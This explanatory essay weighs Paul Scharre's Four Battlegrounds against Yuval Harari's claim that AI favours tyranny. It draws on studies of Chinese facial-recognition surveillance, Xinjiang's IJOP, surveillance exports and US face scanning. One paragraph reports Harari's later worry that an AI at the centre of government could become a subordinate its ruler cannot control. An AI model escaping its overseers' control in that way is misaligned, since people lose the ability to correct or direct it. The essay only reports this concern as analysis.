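# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds on AI surveillance in China and whether AI favors tyranny

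## Harari's argument and Scharre's book

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the American defense analyst Paul Scharre, is about the competition among the United States, China and Europe over artificial intelligence. One of its eight parts covers how the Chinese government uses AI to watch and control its own population. That reporting bears on an argument by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018). In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* in October 2018 and adapted from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari proposed that AI may transfer to dictatorships the practical advantage that democracies held over them in the late twentieth century.

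An autocracy is a state in which free elections cannot remove the rulers and independent courts cannot restrain them. The word covers what Harari calls dictatorships and what Scharre usually calls authoritarian regimes. If AI favors autocracies as such, their advantage must be structural, meaning that it comes from the kind of regime a state has and not from its size, its wealth or its government's particular choices. This is hard to judge from China, which is an autocracy but also has 1.4 billion people and a large technology industry. A Chinese success with AI might owe more to the country's population and industry than to one-party rule.

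### Harari's three premises

Harari begins with work. He writes that earlier machines competed with people mainly in manual skills, while AI competes in cognitive ones, and he knows of no third kind of skill in which humans will always keep an edge. He uses chess as an example. For some years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers played better than computers alone. Then in December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in four hours, won 28 and drew 72 of a hundred games against Stockfish 8, a champion program. By then human partners added almost nothing. If the same happens in other occupations, Harari writes, a "useless class" might emerge by 2050, and people who lose their economic value "might also come to lose their political power."

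The first premise depends on that last step, and Harari defends it only with history. He says that people who were vital to the economy but lacked political power carried out the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions, while the voters who backed Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016 still had political power but feared losing their economic worth. He seems to think that workers have leverage because rulers who need their labor have to bargain with them. This is plausible for an autocracy, where subjects have little else to bargain with, but less obvious for a democracy. Retired people produce little and still have great influence in elections, so a vote can protect people whose labor is no longer in demand, at least while most others keep working.

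The second premise is that AI makes it easy to monitor and manipulate people. Older police states needed huge staffs. In a later interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari said that the Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers but still could not follow everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and microphones can now collect the information, and software can sort it. As an extreme case, the 2018 essay describes an imagined North Korea where citizens wear bracelets that record blood pressure and brain activity, and anyone who reacts with anger to a portrait of Kim Jong Un is sent to a camp.

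Harari's main real example, however, is Israel, which he counts among the democracies. He writes that Israel has built a working prototype of total surveillance in the occupied West Bank, where microphones, cameras, drones and spy software are likely to monitor a Palestinian's phone call, Facebook post or trip to another city. Algorithms search the results for threats, which lets surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million people. He also reports that the system failed in October 2017, when a Palestinian laborer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software mistranslated the Arabic as "Hurt them," and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they found the error.

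So the second premise applies to any government that has such tools and rules people who cannot hold it to account. That includes democracies, which can rule over people who have no vote in their elections, as Israel does in the West Bank. Harari applies the point to voters too. A state might keep its elections while someone who has learned to manipulate people's feelings cheaply and at scale turns democratic politics into "an emotional puppet show."

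Harari's third premise compares democracy and dictatorship as ways of processing data, and he thinks its effect might be the biggest and most frightening of all. A democracy spreads information and decisions across many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, concentration was inefficient because nobody at the center could absorb so much information fast enough to decide well, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy lagged behind the American one. Machine learning makes concentrating data more useful, because a program that learns from examples generally improves when it has more of them. Harari argues that one database with everything about a billion people will yield much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. In his example, a government that ordered all its citizens to have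 their DNA sequenced and to hand over their medical records would gain an immense advantage in genetics and medical research over societies that keep such data private.

Harari is more tentative in the essay than in its title. He writes that AI "may soon swing the pendulum in the opposite direction" and "might make centralized systems far more efficient than diffuse systems," and that the old handicap of autocracies "may become their decisive advantage." He allows that other inventions could spread information out again, and mentions blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, as a candidate too new to judge. He hedges less on the second premise, saying that AI will "almost certainly" let the already powerful consolidate their power. He is thus firmest about power within a state and most tentative about competition between states, although the title suggests that competition is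 the essay's main subject.

His remedy follows from the third premise. Harari argues that people who dislike the prospect of digital dictatorship should find ways to prevent too much data from being concentrated in too few hands, and to keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralized processing. He considers letting governments nationalize data, which would curb the large companies, but hesitates because history gives little reason to trust overly powerful governments. The two goals of his remedy conflict. If pooled data does produce better algorithms, a democracy that breaks up the pools will have worse ones, unless somebody finds an equally effective way to learn from scattered data. Harari admits that neither goal will be easy to achieve and does not say how to achieve the second.

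Harari has since grown more doubtful that AI favors dictatorships. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with *Noema* before the 2024 American election, he called the claim "one prominent hypothesis" and named two weaknesses in it. AI makes mistakes, and a centralized system has no courts, free press or fair elections to correct them. Autocrats also have more to fear from powerful subordinates than from popular revolutions, and an AI at the center of government would be a subordinate that the ruler could not control. This second doubt reverses an assumption in his 2018 essay, where he told readers to fear AI because it would probably always obey its human masters. By 2024 he was insisting that AI is an agent and not a tool.

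### Scharre and *Four Battlegrounds*

Scharre, executive vice president of the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), has a military background. According to his CNAS profile, *Paul Scharre*, he led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. He holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London.

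His starting point is an analogy with the industrial revolution. In an interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, general technologies that raised the countries that adopted them quickly and left slow ones behind. He called the comparison a hypothesis. The four battlegrounds of the title are the resources that he expects to decide who gains:

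- Data is the raw material of machine learning, which somebody has to collect and refine, and Scharre doubts that China's larger population gives it the lead that people often assume.
- Computing power depends on advanced chips, about 90 percent of which came from Taiwan when the book appeared, and on manufacturing equipment from a handful of countries that can refuse to sell it.
- Talent means researchers, and here he sees a great American advantage, since over half of China's best computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school.
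- Institutions are the organizations that put the other resources to use, as when Britain fell behind the United States and Japan in carrier aviation because of quarrels inside its military, although it had the same aircraft technology.

This list departs from Harari's third premise, that a single resource, data, determines which system processes information better. For Scharre, data is one of four resources, and institutions may matter most.

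The third part of Scharre's book, "Repression," covers China's surveillance state in five chapters: "Terror," "Sharp Eyes," "A Better World," "Panopticon" and "Dystopia." They deal with AI-enabled repression, the use of AI to identify, track or censor people so that a government can suppress opposition or a minority. The cases include the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, in China's northwest, the cameras in ordinary Chinese cities, and the sale of similar systems abroad. These are a seventh of the book's chapters, but a hostile *Book review* on the forum LessWrong estimated that Chinese oppression takes up about a quarter of the book, and accused Scharre of using it to steer Americans toward war. What the reviewer quotes doesn't fully support that accusation. The reviewer also complains that Scharre never seems willing to imagine AI taking over jobs that it could not yet do in 2022.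 If so, the book offers little evidence against Harari's premise about lost economic value, and its evidence bears on his other two premises.

Scharre argues that unless the United States and other democracies work together to lead in AI and shape the rules for its use, they risk "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism." Siddarth (2023) quotes the line in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, a review for the *Journal of Democracy*, and accepts much of the program Scharre builds on it, such as easier immigration for skilled researchers. But she objects that he calls on democracies to offer a positive agenda for governing AI without supplying one. He says little, for instance, about the few private companies that control the most advanced models, or about how citizens could take part in decisions on AI.

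In a passage that the news site Breaking Defense printed as *How AI became 'the autocrat's new toolkit'* (2023), Scharre compares the use of facial recognition in China and at an American airport. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into numbers and compares them with stored faces to find a match. "The difference isn't the technology, per se, but how it is used," he writes, and he credits elections, courts and a free press with limiting its use in America. On that view, AI has no political leaning of its own. He later goes further, warning that AI "risks locking in authoritarianism" by making it harder for people to rise up, and that the spread of surveillance could tilt the global balance between freedom and authoritarianism. The two positions are compatible, since the same tool can do little harm under one regime and make another permanent, but only the second comes close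 to Harari's.

Harari and Scharre differ more in their remedies than in their fears. Harari wants to stop both companies and governments from amassing data. Scharre wants democracies to be strong in AI and to set the norms for everyone else, and he relies on their institutions to prevent abuse of that strength at home. The West Bank is a difficult case for Scharre because Israel's democratic checks did not stop it from building the kind of system there that Harari describes.

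### Three meanings of "AI favors tyranny"

The phrase can mean that existing autocracies become more secure, that more countries become autocratic, or that autocracies outcompete democracies. Any one of these could be true without the others. A government might use AI to stay in power while its economy declines, and autocracy might spread among poor states while democracies keep their lead in science and arms.

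If monitoring is cheap, as Harari assumes, autocracies should become more secure, which is what Scharre means by locking in. Through this process, called entrenchment, a regime becomes harder to remove because its tools of control also prevent organized opposition. The number of cameras in a country is poor evidence of entrenchment, since governments buy many things that do not work. Better evidence would show that unrest falls after the police acquire the technology, and by more than it would have otherwise. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this in records of unrest and government purchasing across China. They found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. This does not show that a regime will last, because autocrats also lose power to their own generals and colleagues.

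Whether there are more autocracies depends partly on how countries are counted. The Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project draws on some 4,200 scholars and other experts and sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies, according to the University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026). Electoral autocracies hold votes that are not free or fair enough to threaten the rulers. WEXFO's *V-Dem 2026 freedom of expression under historic pressure* (2026) reports the latest count as 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74 percent of the world's people living under autocratic rule. The share was 50 percent in 2005, according to the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

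These figures show a trend but not its cause. Scharre dates the wave of autocratization to the mid-2000s, more than a decade before the 2018 facial recognition deal between Zimbabwe and a Chinese company that opens his account of exports. AI surveillance is therefore very unlikely to have started the wave, though it may be prolonging it. To show this, researchers would need to find that countries that acquired such systems lost more freedom than similar countries that did not. They would also need to rule out the likelier explanation, that governments already becoming autocratic were the most eager buyers.

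Harari's premise is that data makes autocracies more competitive, a claim that fails unless the advantage is structural. Evidence could come from comparing economic growth, scientific output and military strength in autocracies and democracies of similar size and wealth. Beraja and colleagues offer some support for Harari's claim. They found that Chinese AI firms that won government contracts went on to innovate more, for commercial customers as well as for the state. But a result from one country is not enough to conclude that autocracies innovate faster than democracies, and American firms have also grown on government contracts.

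## Surveillance in China and whether it secures the regime

### Cameras and faces

Scharre's warning that AI could lock in authoritarianism draws mostly on China, where he went to see the technology in use. In an NPR interview about the book, *When it comes to the dangers of AI, surveillance poses more risk*, he describes cameras on light poles, at intersections and halfway down the block, so many that he would count those on a single pole. The cameras are in plain view, and he thinks the Communist Party wants people to remember that it is watching. If so, a camera can deter someone even if no police officer looks at the picture.

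Scharre's figure of 500 million cameras is secondhand and several years old. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites the market research firm IHS Markit, which estimated that China had 176 million cameras in public and private places in 2016 and expected 626 million by 2020. So 500 million fits China at about the start of this decade. In Feinberg, Wang and Patja's interview *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (2026), the human rights advocate Yaqiu Wang said that the total is hard to know but that there is about one camera for every two or three people, which would mean 470 million to 700 million cameras for 1.4 billion people. Scharre's figure is therefore still roughly right, although only some of the cameras have facial recognition.

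Scharre says that the government needs AI because people could not watch so many cameras. If one guard could follow 50 screens, 500 million cameras would take 10 million guards at any moment, or 30 million in three shifts. Facial recognition removes most of that work, in four steps:

1. The software finds a face in the picture and adjusts it to a standard size and position.
2. A neural network, a program that has learned from a great many example photographs, turns the face into a list of numbers. Two pictures of one person should give similar lists, and pictures of different people should give dissimilar ones.
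3. The software measures how far this list is from a stored one.
4. If the distance is below a threshold that the operator has chosen, it reports a match.

At a checkpoint, the software may only have to compare a traveler's face with the photograph on an identity card. To name a stranger in a crowd, it has to compare the face with every face in a database, so even a small error rate can produce many wrong matches. Suppose the database holds 10 million faces and the software makes a wrong match once in a million comparisons. Each search then returns about ten wrong names, along with the right one if the software finds it. A stricter threshold for a match would remove some of the wrong names, but the software would then miss the right person more often.

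The same software would raise one false alarm for every thousand passers-by if it searched a list of only 1,000 wanted people. Facial recognition is thus much better at spotting known dissidents than at identifying any passer-by, but Chinese police have bought it for both purposes. Beraja and colleagues describe a 2018 contract in which a city police department in Heilongjiang, in the northeast, ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. When a search returns ten or thirty names, police can narrow them down by checking whose phone was nearby, but this requires other data, such as phone locations, on everyone in the database.

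### One resident of Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines information on residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to access the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Without a password, neither organization could see the central system, but the app's code showed what officials had to record and which people they had to investigate.

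The Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet that an anonymous source sent to Radio Free Asia, links this surveillance system to individual people. It names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) follows one of them, a woman it calls Ms. T.

The authorities began by collecting data on everyone. They took DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and visiting officials recorded details as specific as a person's exact height and the color of their car. Machines at some checkpoints read the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge. The police could also see who bought gasoline and which households used an unusual amount of electricity. The IJOP flagged Ms. T for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign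 number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it. The list gives the length of Ms. T's four calls in seconds.

After someone is flagged, officials receive what the app calls an investigative mission, with the person's details and a form to fill in. The form covers relatives, bank accounts and any use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. At the end, the official records whether the police should investigate further. The copy that Human Rights Watch examined dates from November 2017, so the officers who dealt with Ms. T may have used an earlier version. According to her sister, they interrogated Ms. T around the time she was detained and asked about the sister because she lived abroad.

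They then sent Ms. T to a political education camp. The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom had been detainees or staff in facilities there. Former camp detainees said that they had no lawyer and no way to challenge the decision. They generally spent between two and eighteen months in the camps, and nobody told them at the start how long it would be. Ms. T's sister later heard that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only on weekends.

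The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centers, set up to counter terrorism, that people could leave at any time. It says they have been closed since 2019. OHCHR concluded that they were places of large-scale arbitrary detention, though it could not confirm how many people they held. It relied on Human Rights Watch for its description of the IJOP app, so it does not independently confirm how the app works. Its interviews do support the account of why people were detained, since some former detainees said they were held for having a foreign connection or downloading WhatsApp. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about a tenth of the detentions on the Aksu List, and Human Rights Watch found that they alleged no act of violence even in those cases.

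Surveillance in Xinjiang relies less on AI than the authorities advertise. Human Rights Watch found that much of the IJOP seems to follow simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate," and could not establish whether the central system does anything more advanced. Facial recognition helps to identify people at checkpoints, but officials do much of the other monitoring. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit residents regularly, and by government figures that OHCHR cites, 1.1 million officials have since "paired up" with 1.6 million local people, often staying in their homes. Harari's premise that AI lets a state monitor people with few staff does not fit Xinjiang well.

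The work was also less precise than the government claims. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that once he and his colleagues were given arrest quotas, they began arresting people at random, including drunkards and people they thought lazy, and accusing them of extremism. Later, worn out by the number of checks, they would ask a villager whether he had been working in his fields and, if he said yes, report that all was well. This account comes from one anonymous witness, but some former detainees told OHCHR that they had also heard officials had a quota to fill. Such false reports illustrate the dictator's dilemma, in which rulers who punish honest speech lose reliable information about their own country.

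The Chinese government says there has been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since 2016. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that AI prevented attacks, because the police introduced the IJOP together with mass detention, checkpoints and officials in people's homes, any of which could have stopped attacks without the IJOP.

### The companies and the sanctions

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP through one subsidiary, and another subsidiary wrote the app. Hikvision, a camera maker that also belongs to CETC, won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment for the IJOP. The role of Megvii, a facial recognition company, is less certain. Human Rights Watch found code from Megvii's Face++ software in the app and reported that officials used it to check faces against identity photographs, but later issued a correction saying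 the code did not work. ICIJ's *Uighur repression turbocharged by technology, confidential documents show* still lists Megvii and Huawei among the companies that contributed to surveillance in the region. Megvii's main competitors, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk, have also sold facial recognition to Chinese police.

The United States responded mainly with export controls. In August 2018 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American technology to CETC, citing national security. In October 2019 it restricted sales to Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, citing the repression in Xinjiang, and it added CloudWalk in 2020. American suppliers now need a license to sell these companies components such as chips.

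These measures raise the companies' costs but still let them sell to their best customer, the Chinese government. Beraja and colleagues counted 1,095 facial recognition firms with at least one contract from Chinese police or other security agencies between 2013 and 2019, so police who could not buy from one of the five would have had many other suppliers. The economist David Yang said in a talk on the research, CSIS's *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, that Chinese companies had made six of the ten best facial recognition programs in a US government ranking. CETC was still selling the IJOP after the sanctions began. Human Rights Watch found a January 2020 document showing that the company had built one for nearly $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of a region with many Hui Muslims.

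### Does surveillance prevent unrest?

"AI-tocracy," which Yang co-wrote, is the best test so far of whether AI is entrenching the Chinese regime. Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of world news. From 2,997,105 government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, they identified 28,023 that security agencies had signed with facial recognition firms. They then compared unrest and contracts across prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

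Local police purchases of facial recognition rose only slightly just before unrest, but markedly in the quarter after it. Something else, such as an economic slump, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. To rule this out, the economists used the weather, because people are more likely to protest on fine days and fine weather gives the police no other reason to buy software. Purchases also rose after unrest that the economists could predict from the weather alone.

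It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. The places that buy the most facial recognition are those where the police expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore asked whether fine weather still brought people out where the police already had a lot of it. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = a × (fine weather) − b × (fine weather × AI already bought) + other factors,

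and found that both a and b were positive. Fine weather led to unrest, but to less of it where the police had bought more AI. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, so the result is unlikely to come simply from richer or more modern cities buying more technology.

The economists write that they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest, in a passage quoted in MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*. Their measure of unrest is also broad. Only about a quarter of the incidents in their sample were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Censorship could have kept some incidents out of the news, although the totals were close to those from Radio Free Asia, which the Chinese government does not control.

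The police appear to have used the software. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of the study's 2021 draft, adds that a year after buying facial recognition, the police were hiring fewer officers and assigning more of the new ones to desk jobs. This fits the idea that AI makes monitoring cheap better than Xinjiang does.

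In the other half of the study, Beraja and colleagues looked at companies that won their first police contract in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Contracts from other public bodies in the same places had a smaller effect. The economists suggest that police contracts give a firm money and surveillance data that it can reuse to train other products. They conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because unrest leads to contracts, contracts to better software, and better software to less unrest. But they measured innovation by counting new products and major upgrades, most of which they describe as small inventions.

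Even if its findings are correct, the study shows less than Scharre's phrase implies. It covers local unrest, whereas entrenchment depends on whether anyone can organize against the national leadership. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI, at least not yet. Their data on unrest also end in 2020, two years before the largest test.

### Protest since 2022

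In 2022, months of growing anger at the government's zero-COVID lockdowns led to the "white paper" protests, in which people held up blank sheets of paper and some directly criticized the central leadership. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) treat this as evidence that control of the internet does not give the state full control of the streets. The protests are good evidence that surveillance does not make protest across many cities impossible, but weaker evidence that the regime is insecure, since the government dropped most COVID restrictions in December 2022 and the party stayed in power.

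Carrozza and colleagues also cite the China Dissent Monitor, which has recorded more and more protests as surveillance has spread. But the number of protests also depends on how many people have something to protest about, so the rise does not show that surveillance fails to deter people. Suppose a region has 1,000 serious disputes a year and 10 percent of them lead to a protest, for a total of 100. If a slump doubles the disputes to 2,000 while new cameras cut the share to 7 percent, there will be 140 protests, but without the cameras there would have been 200. A count can also rise because the people keeping it get better at finding protests. Carrozza and colleagues grant that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, and their evidence is compatible with the weather result in "AI-tocracy."

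Whether a protest threatens the regime also depends on its subject. Many of these protests are about unpaid wages, seized land, pollution or local corruption, and the central government can blame these on employers and local officials. Some scholars even think news of local unrest helps Beijing learn what its officials are doing. A regime could therefore face more of these protests every year without being any closer to losing power. Protests like those of 2022, which targeted the leadership itself, are a better sign of whether the regime is entrenched, but they are too rare to reveal a trend.

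AI's contribution is also difficult to separate from what people do. Carrozza and colleagues stress that the party still relies on neighborhood committees, local officials and community police stations, and OHCHR describes documents showing that police in Xinjiang use informants. The party had many of these means of control decades before it had facial recognition. AI probably makes them more effective, but the regime would still have them without it.

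The clearest recent change is in censorship. Older filters blocked particular words, so people evaded them by posting photographs of handwritten messages or by using a nonexistent date in May to refer to June 4, the day of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Wang says AI now catches many such references and can detect writing in pictures. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, are well suited to this because they can take a phrase's context into account. Wang thinks evasion is now much harder but still possible. She says so many names for Xi Jinping are banned that readers take "him" to mean Xi, and the censors cannot ban that word without making the Chinese internet unusable.

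There is less evidence that language models have changed police work. The police tools Wang describes recognize faces, voices and gaits, and she does not know how well gait recognition works beyond what the government and the companies selling it claim. Exhausted officials in Xinjiang file reports from their phones, and a language model could read these far faster than their superiors can. But it could not verify what the reports say, such as whether a villager had really spent the day in his fields.

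## Surveillance exports and whether democratic checks hold

### Zimbabwe and CloudWalk

Scharre begins his account of exports in Zimbabwe, whose government signed a partnership in 2018 with CloudWalk, a company that sells facial recognition to Chinese police. According to Scharre, CloudWalk was to build a national database of faces and surveillance systems for airports, railways and bus stations. Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former Zimbabwean ambassador to China, presented the technology as a convenience that would let people pay for groceries by scanning their faces. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, pointed out that the state security services would use it too, in a country where the authorities had recently cracked down violently after an election.

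In return, Zimbabwe agreed to let CloudWalk send data on millions of faces to China. The data was valuable for training because a neural network trained on few African faces is likely to turn the faces of different African people into similar lists of numbers, and so to mismatch them more often. More photographs of Chinese people would do little to fix this. Yao Zhiqiang, a CloudWalk executive, said that software tailored to African faces differs considerably from software tailored to Asian ones, because of bone structure as well as color. Harari's example of a database covering a billion people leaves out this need for variety, which gave Zimbabwe, a small and poor country, something to trade.

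It is unclear how much of the deal the two sides carried out. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* reports that the government realized how valuable its citizens' data was to China and demanded better terms, and that Hikvision then made its own offer. Despite its headline, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* says only that the company was "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. Zimbabwe did keep buying Chinese surveillance technology. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) describes a $100 million contract with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, for a police surveillance network, of which the government had paid $20 million in 2020. Scharre's account is therefore good evidence of what each side wanted in 2018, but weaker evidence of what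 Zimbabwe's police can do now.

### Hardware, training and laws

The political scientist Sheena Greitens, whom Scharre cites, counted at least eighty countries using Chinese surveillance and policing technology. Much of the trade is in safe city systems, packages of cameras, networks and analysis software that companies sell to governments for policing. Huawei has installed 2,000 cameras in Nairobi and is helping to set up 1,000 with facial recognition in Belgrade. Its software can reportedly follow people and cars, estimate the size of a crowd and alert the police to "abnormal behavior" such as loitering. The company says it has supplied 700 cities in more than 100 countries.

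Huawei has a commercial interest in a high count, and neither count measures repression, since its customers include France and Germany as well as Uganda. Scharre mentions a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei technicians helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which is much better evidence of harm than a list of contracts. Lighthouse Reports' *False Promise of Biometrics* adds that Uganda has spent $126 million with Huawei on a system that can recognize faces and number plates. But someone in Mozambique told the same reporters that biometric technology "is mostly a way for Mozambican companies to make money," and some of the eighty countries may also have bought systems that do little except make money for companies.

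Scharre finds China's export of laws and policies more troubling than its export of hardware. He cites the advocacy group Freedom House, which found that China had held training sessions on managing the internet and information for officials from more than thirty countries, including a two-week "Seminar on Cyberspace Management" in 2017. An academy in southern China has taught over 400 officials from Southeast Asia about the Chinese model of government, including how to "guide public opinion" online. Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam adopted restrictive media and cybersecurity laws soon after Chinese engagement there. Zimbabwe, whose officials had also attended seminars, pushed for a similar law.

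Scharre has reason to worry about laws, since governments can use them to punish people for what they write even where the police have no cameras. But his evidence that the training caused the laws is weak. A government that sends officials to learn how to guide public opinion probably wanted to do so already, and might have passed the same law without the training. Testing whether the training had an effect would require comparing these countries with similar ones that sent no officials.

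### Supply and demand

Scharre puts companies' desire for profit and international demand first among the causes of surveillance's spread, and says that many governments are "all too happy to emulate China's example." The American companies IBM, Palantir and Cisco have also sold AI surveillance technology abroad, and 51 percent of advanced democracies use such technology, according to an index by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. But Scharre also stresses that the Chinese government offers loans that make digital projects cheaper for developing countries, and he thinks it does so partly to spread its model of government.

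The best data on this trade come from the economists who wrote "AI-tocracy." Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 international deals in facial recognition between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. The economists then asked whether China sells this technology disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, a group they define by a low score on a standard rating of political regimes. In simplified form, they estimated

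chance that a country buys a technology from China = a × (autocracy or weak democracy) + b × (facial recognition) + c × (both) + other factors,

with several other advanced technologies for comparison. The number that matters is c, because it removes any general tendency of these countries to buy Chinese goods. It came to about 0.22, so autocracies and weak democracies were some 22 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition than their other purchases would suggest. For American exports c was close to zero.

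However, the economists write in a summary for the Taipei Times that China's exports are split about equally between mature democracies and a second group, autocracies and weak democracies. Mature democracies buy more overall, with an average of 18 deals each from all exporters, compared with 8.5 for the second group.

Two results suggest that demand explains the sales better than supply does. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition, which counts against the idea that Beijing's money drives the sales. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more of it in years of unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest, which is large by the usual standards, raised the chance of a Chinese deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, so governments seem to have been reacting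 to it. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern.

It is harder to say whether the purchases then made these countries less free. Beraja and colleagues found that election quality also declined in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese facial recognition during unrest. They think the more likely explanation is that governments seeking tighter control both buy cameras and undermine elections, not that the technology caused the decline. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that estimate is less precise. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

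They also report that 1 of 21 countries with high imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 with low imports. This is weak evidence of entrenchment because it rests on only six cases. If imports made no difference, chance would put one or none of the six in the high-import group about one time in nine.

### Aspiring autocracies

Carrozza and colleagues argue that countries that are still becoming autocratic are most at risk. A government without China's long-established network of people on the ground used to find it hard to monitor its population, but it can now buy important parts of a surveillance system ready-made. They list Myanmar's military junta as an interested buyer, along with three semi-democratic or democratic states: Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia. They also warn that a facial recognition network connected to national identity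 records is difficult to remove, so a government that loses an election may leave it to a worse successor.

The argument is plausible, and if it is right, AI would affect the number of autocracies more than the security of existing ones. But it conflicts with the same authors' claim that China's control rests on that network. If that claim is true, a country that buys only the cameras gets the less important part. Zimbabwe's slow progress with CloudWalk suggests that even the cameras are not easy to put to use. Still, an aspiring autocrat may not need to watch everyone. Following a few hundred journalists, lawyers and opposition organizers could be enough to win an unfair election, and facial recognition is much more accurate with a short list.

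The trade data cannot settle this, because the economists put weak democracies and autocracies in one group and their deals end in 2021.

### The face scan at Dulles

If established democracies buy the same technology without becoming autocratic, something must restrain its use. Scharre illustrates this with his own arrival at Dulles airport outside Washington, where US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) scanned his face. CBP informed travelers on a screen that it would keep their information for twelve hours if they were US citizens and fourteen days if they were certain foreign visitors. Scharre had already read about the system in the *Washington Post*. Elected representatives had written the laws governing CBP, and anyone who suspected abuse could take the government to an independent court. Groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued several agencies, and some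 cities and states had banned or limited facial recognition by police.

Scharre admits that there is not yet a democratic model for using facial recognition, and that the American process for setting rules is slow and messy. He argues that different democracies may reach different rules, and that the rules are legitimate if the process behind them is "inclusive, transparent, and representative of society."

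The American government has since extended face scanning from the airport to the street. In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer photographs someone, and the app sends the picture to the service that CBP uses to match travelers' faces. If that finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search the government's largest biometric database. According to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, people cannot decline to be scanned, and the government will keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years, compared with twelve hours at Dulles.

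ICE had used its facial recognition app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026, according to *WIRED* reporting summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. *WIRED* also found that the app cannot verify who someone is, and that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) approved it after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that the app was integral to an operation in Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. The government also plans to extend such scanning to local police. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand agencies could get an app that checks a person's immigration status.

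The press has worked best of the checks Scharre lists. Reporters exposed the app and used public records law to obtain the department's own description of it, which no Chinese newspaper could do with the IJOP. Civil society also responded. For example, the privacy group EPIC (2025) published a coalition's letter of concern to the department's chief privacy officer.

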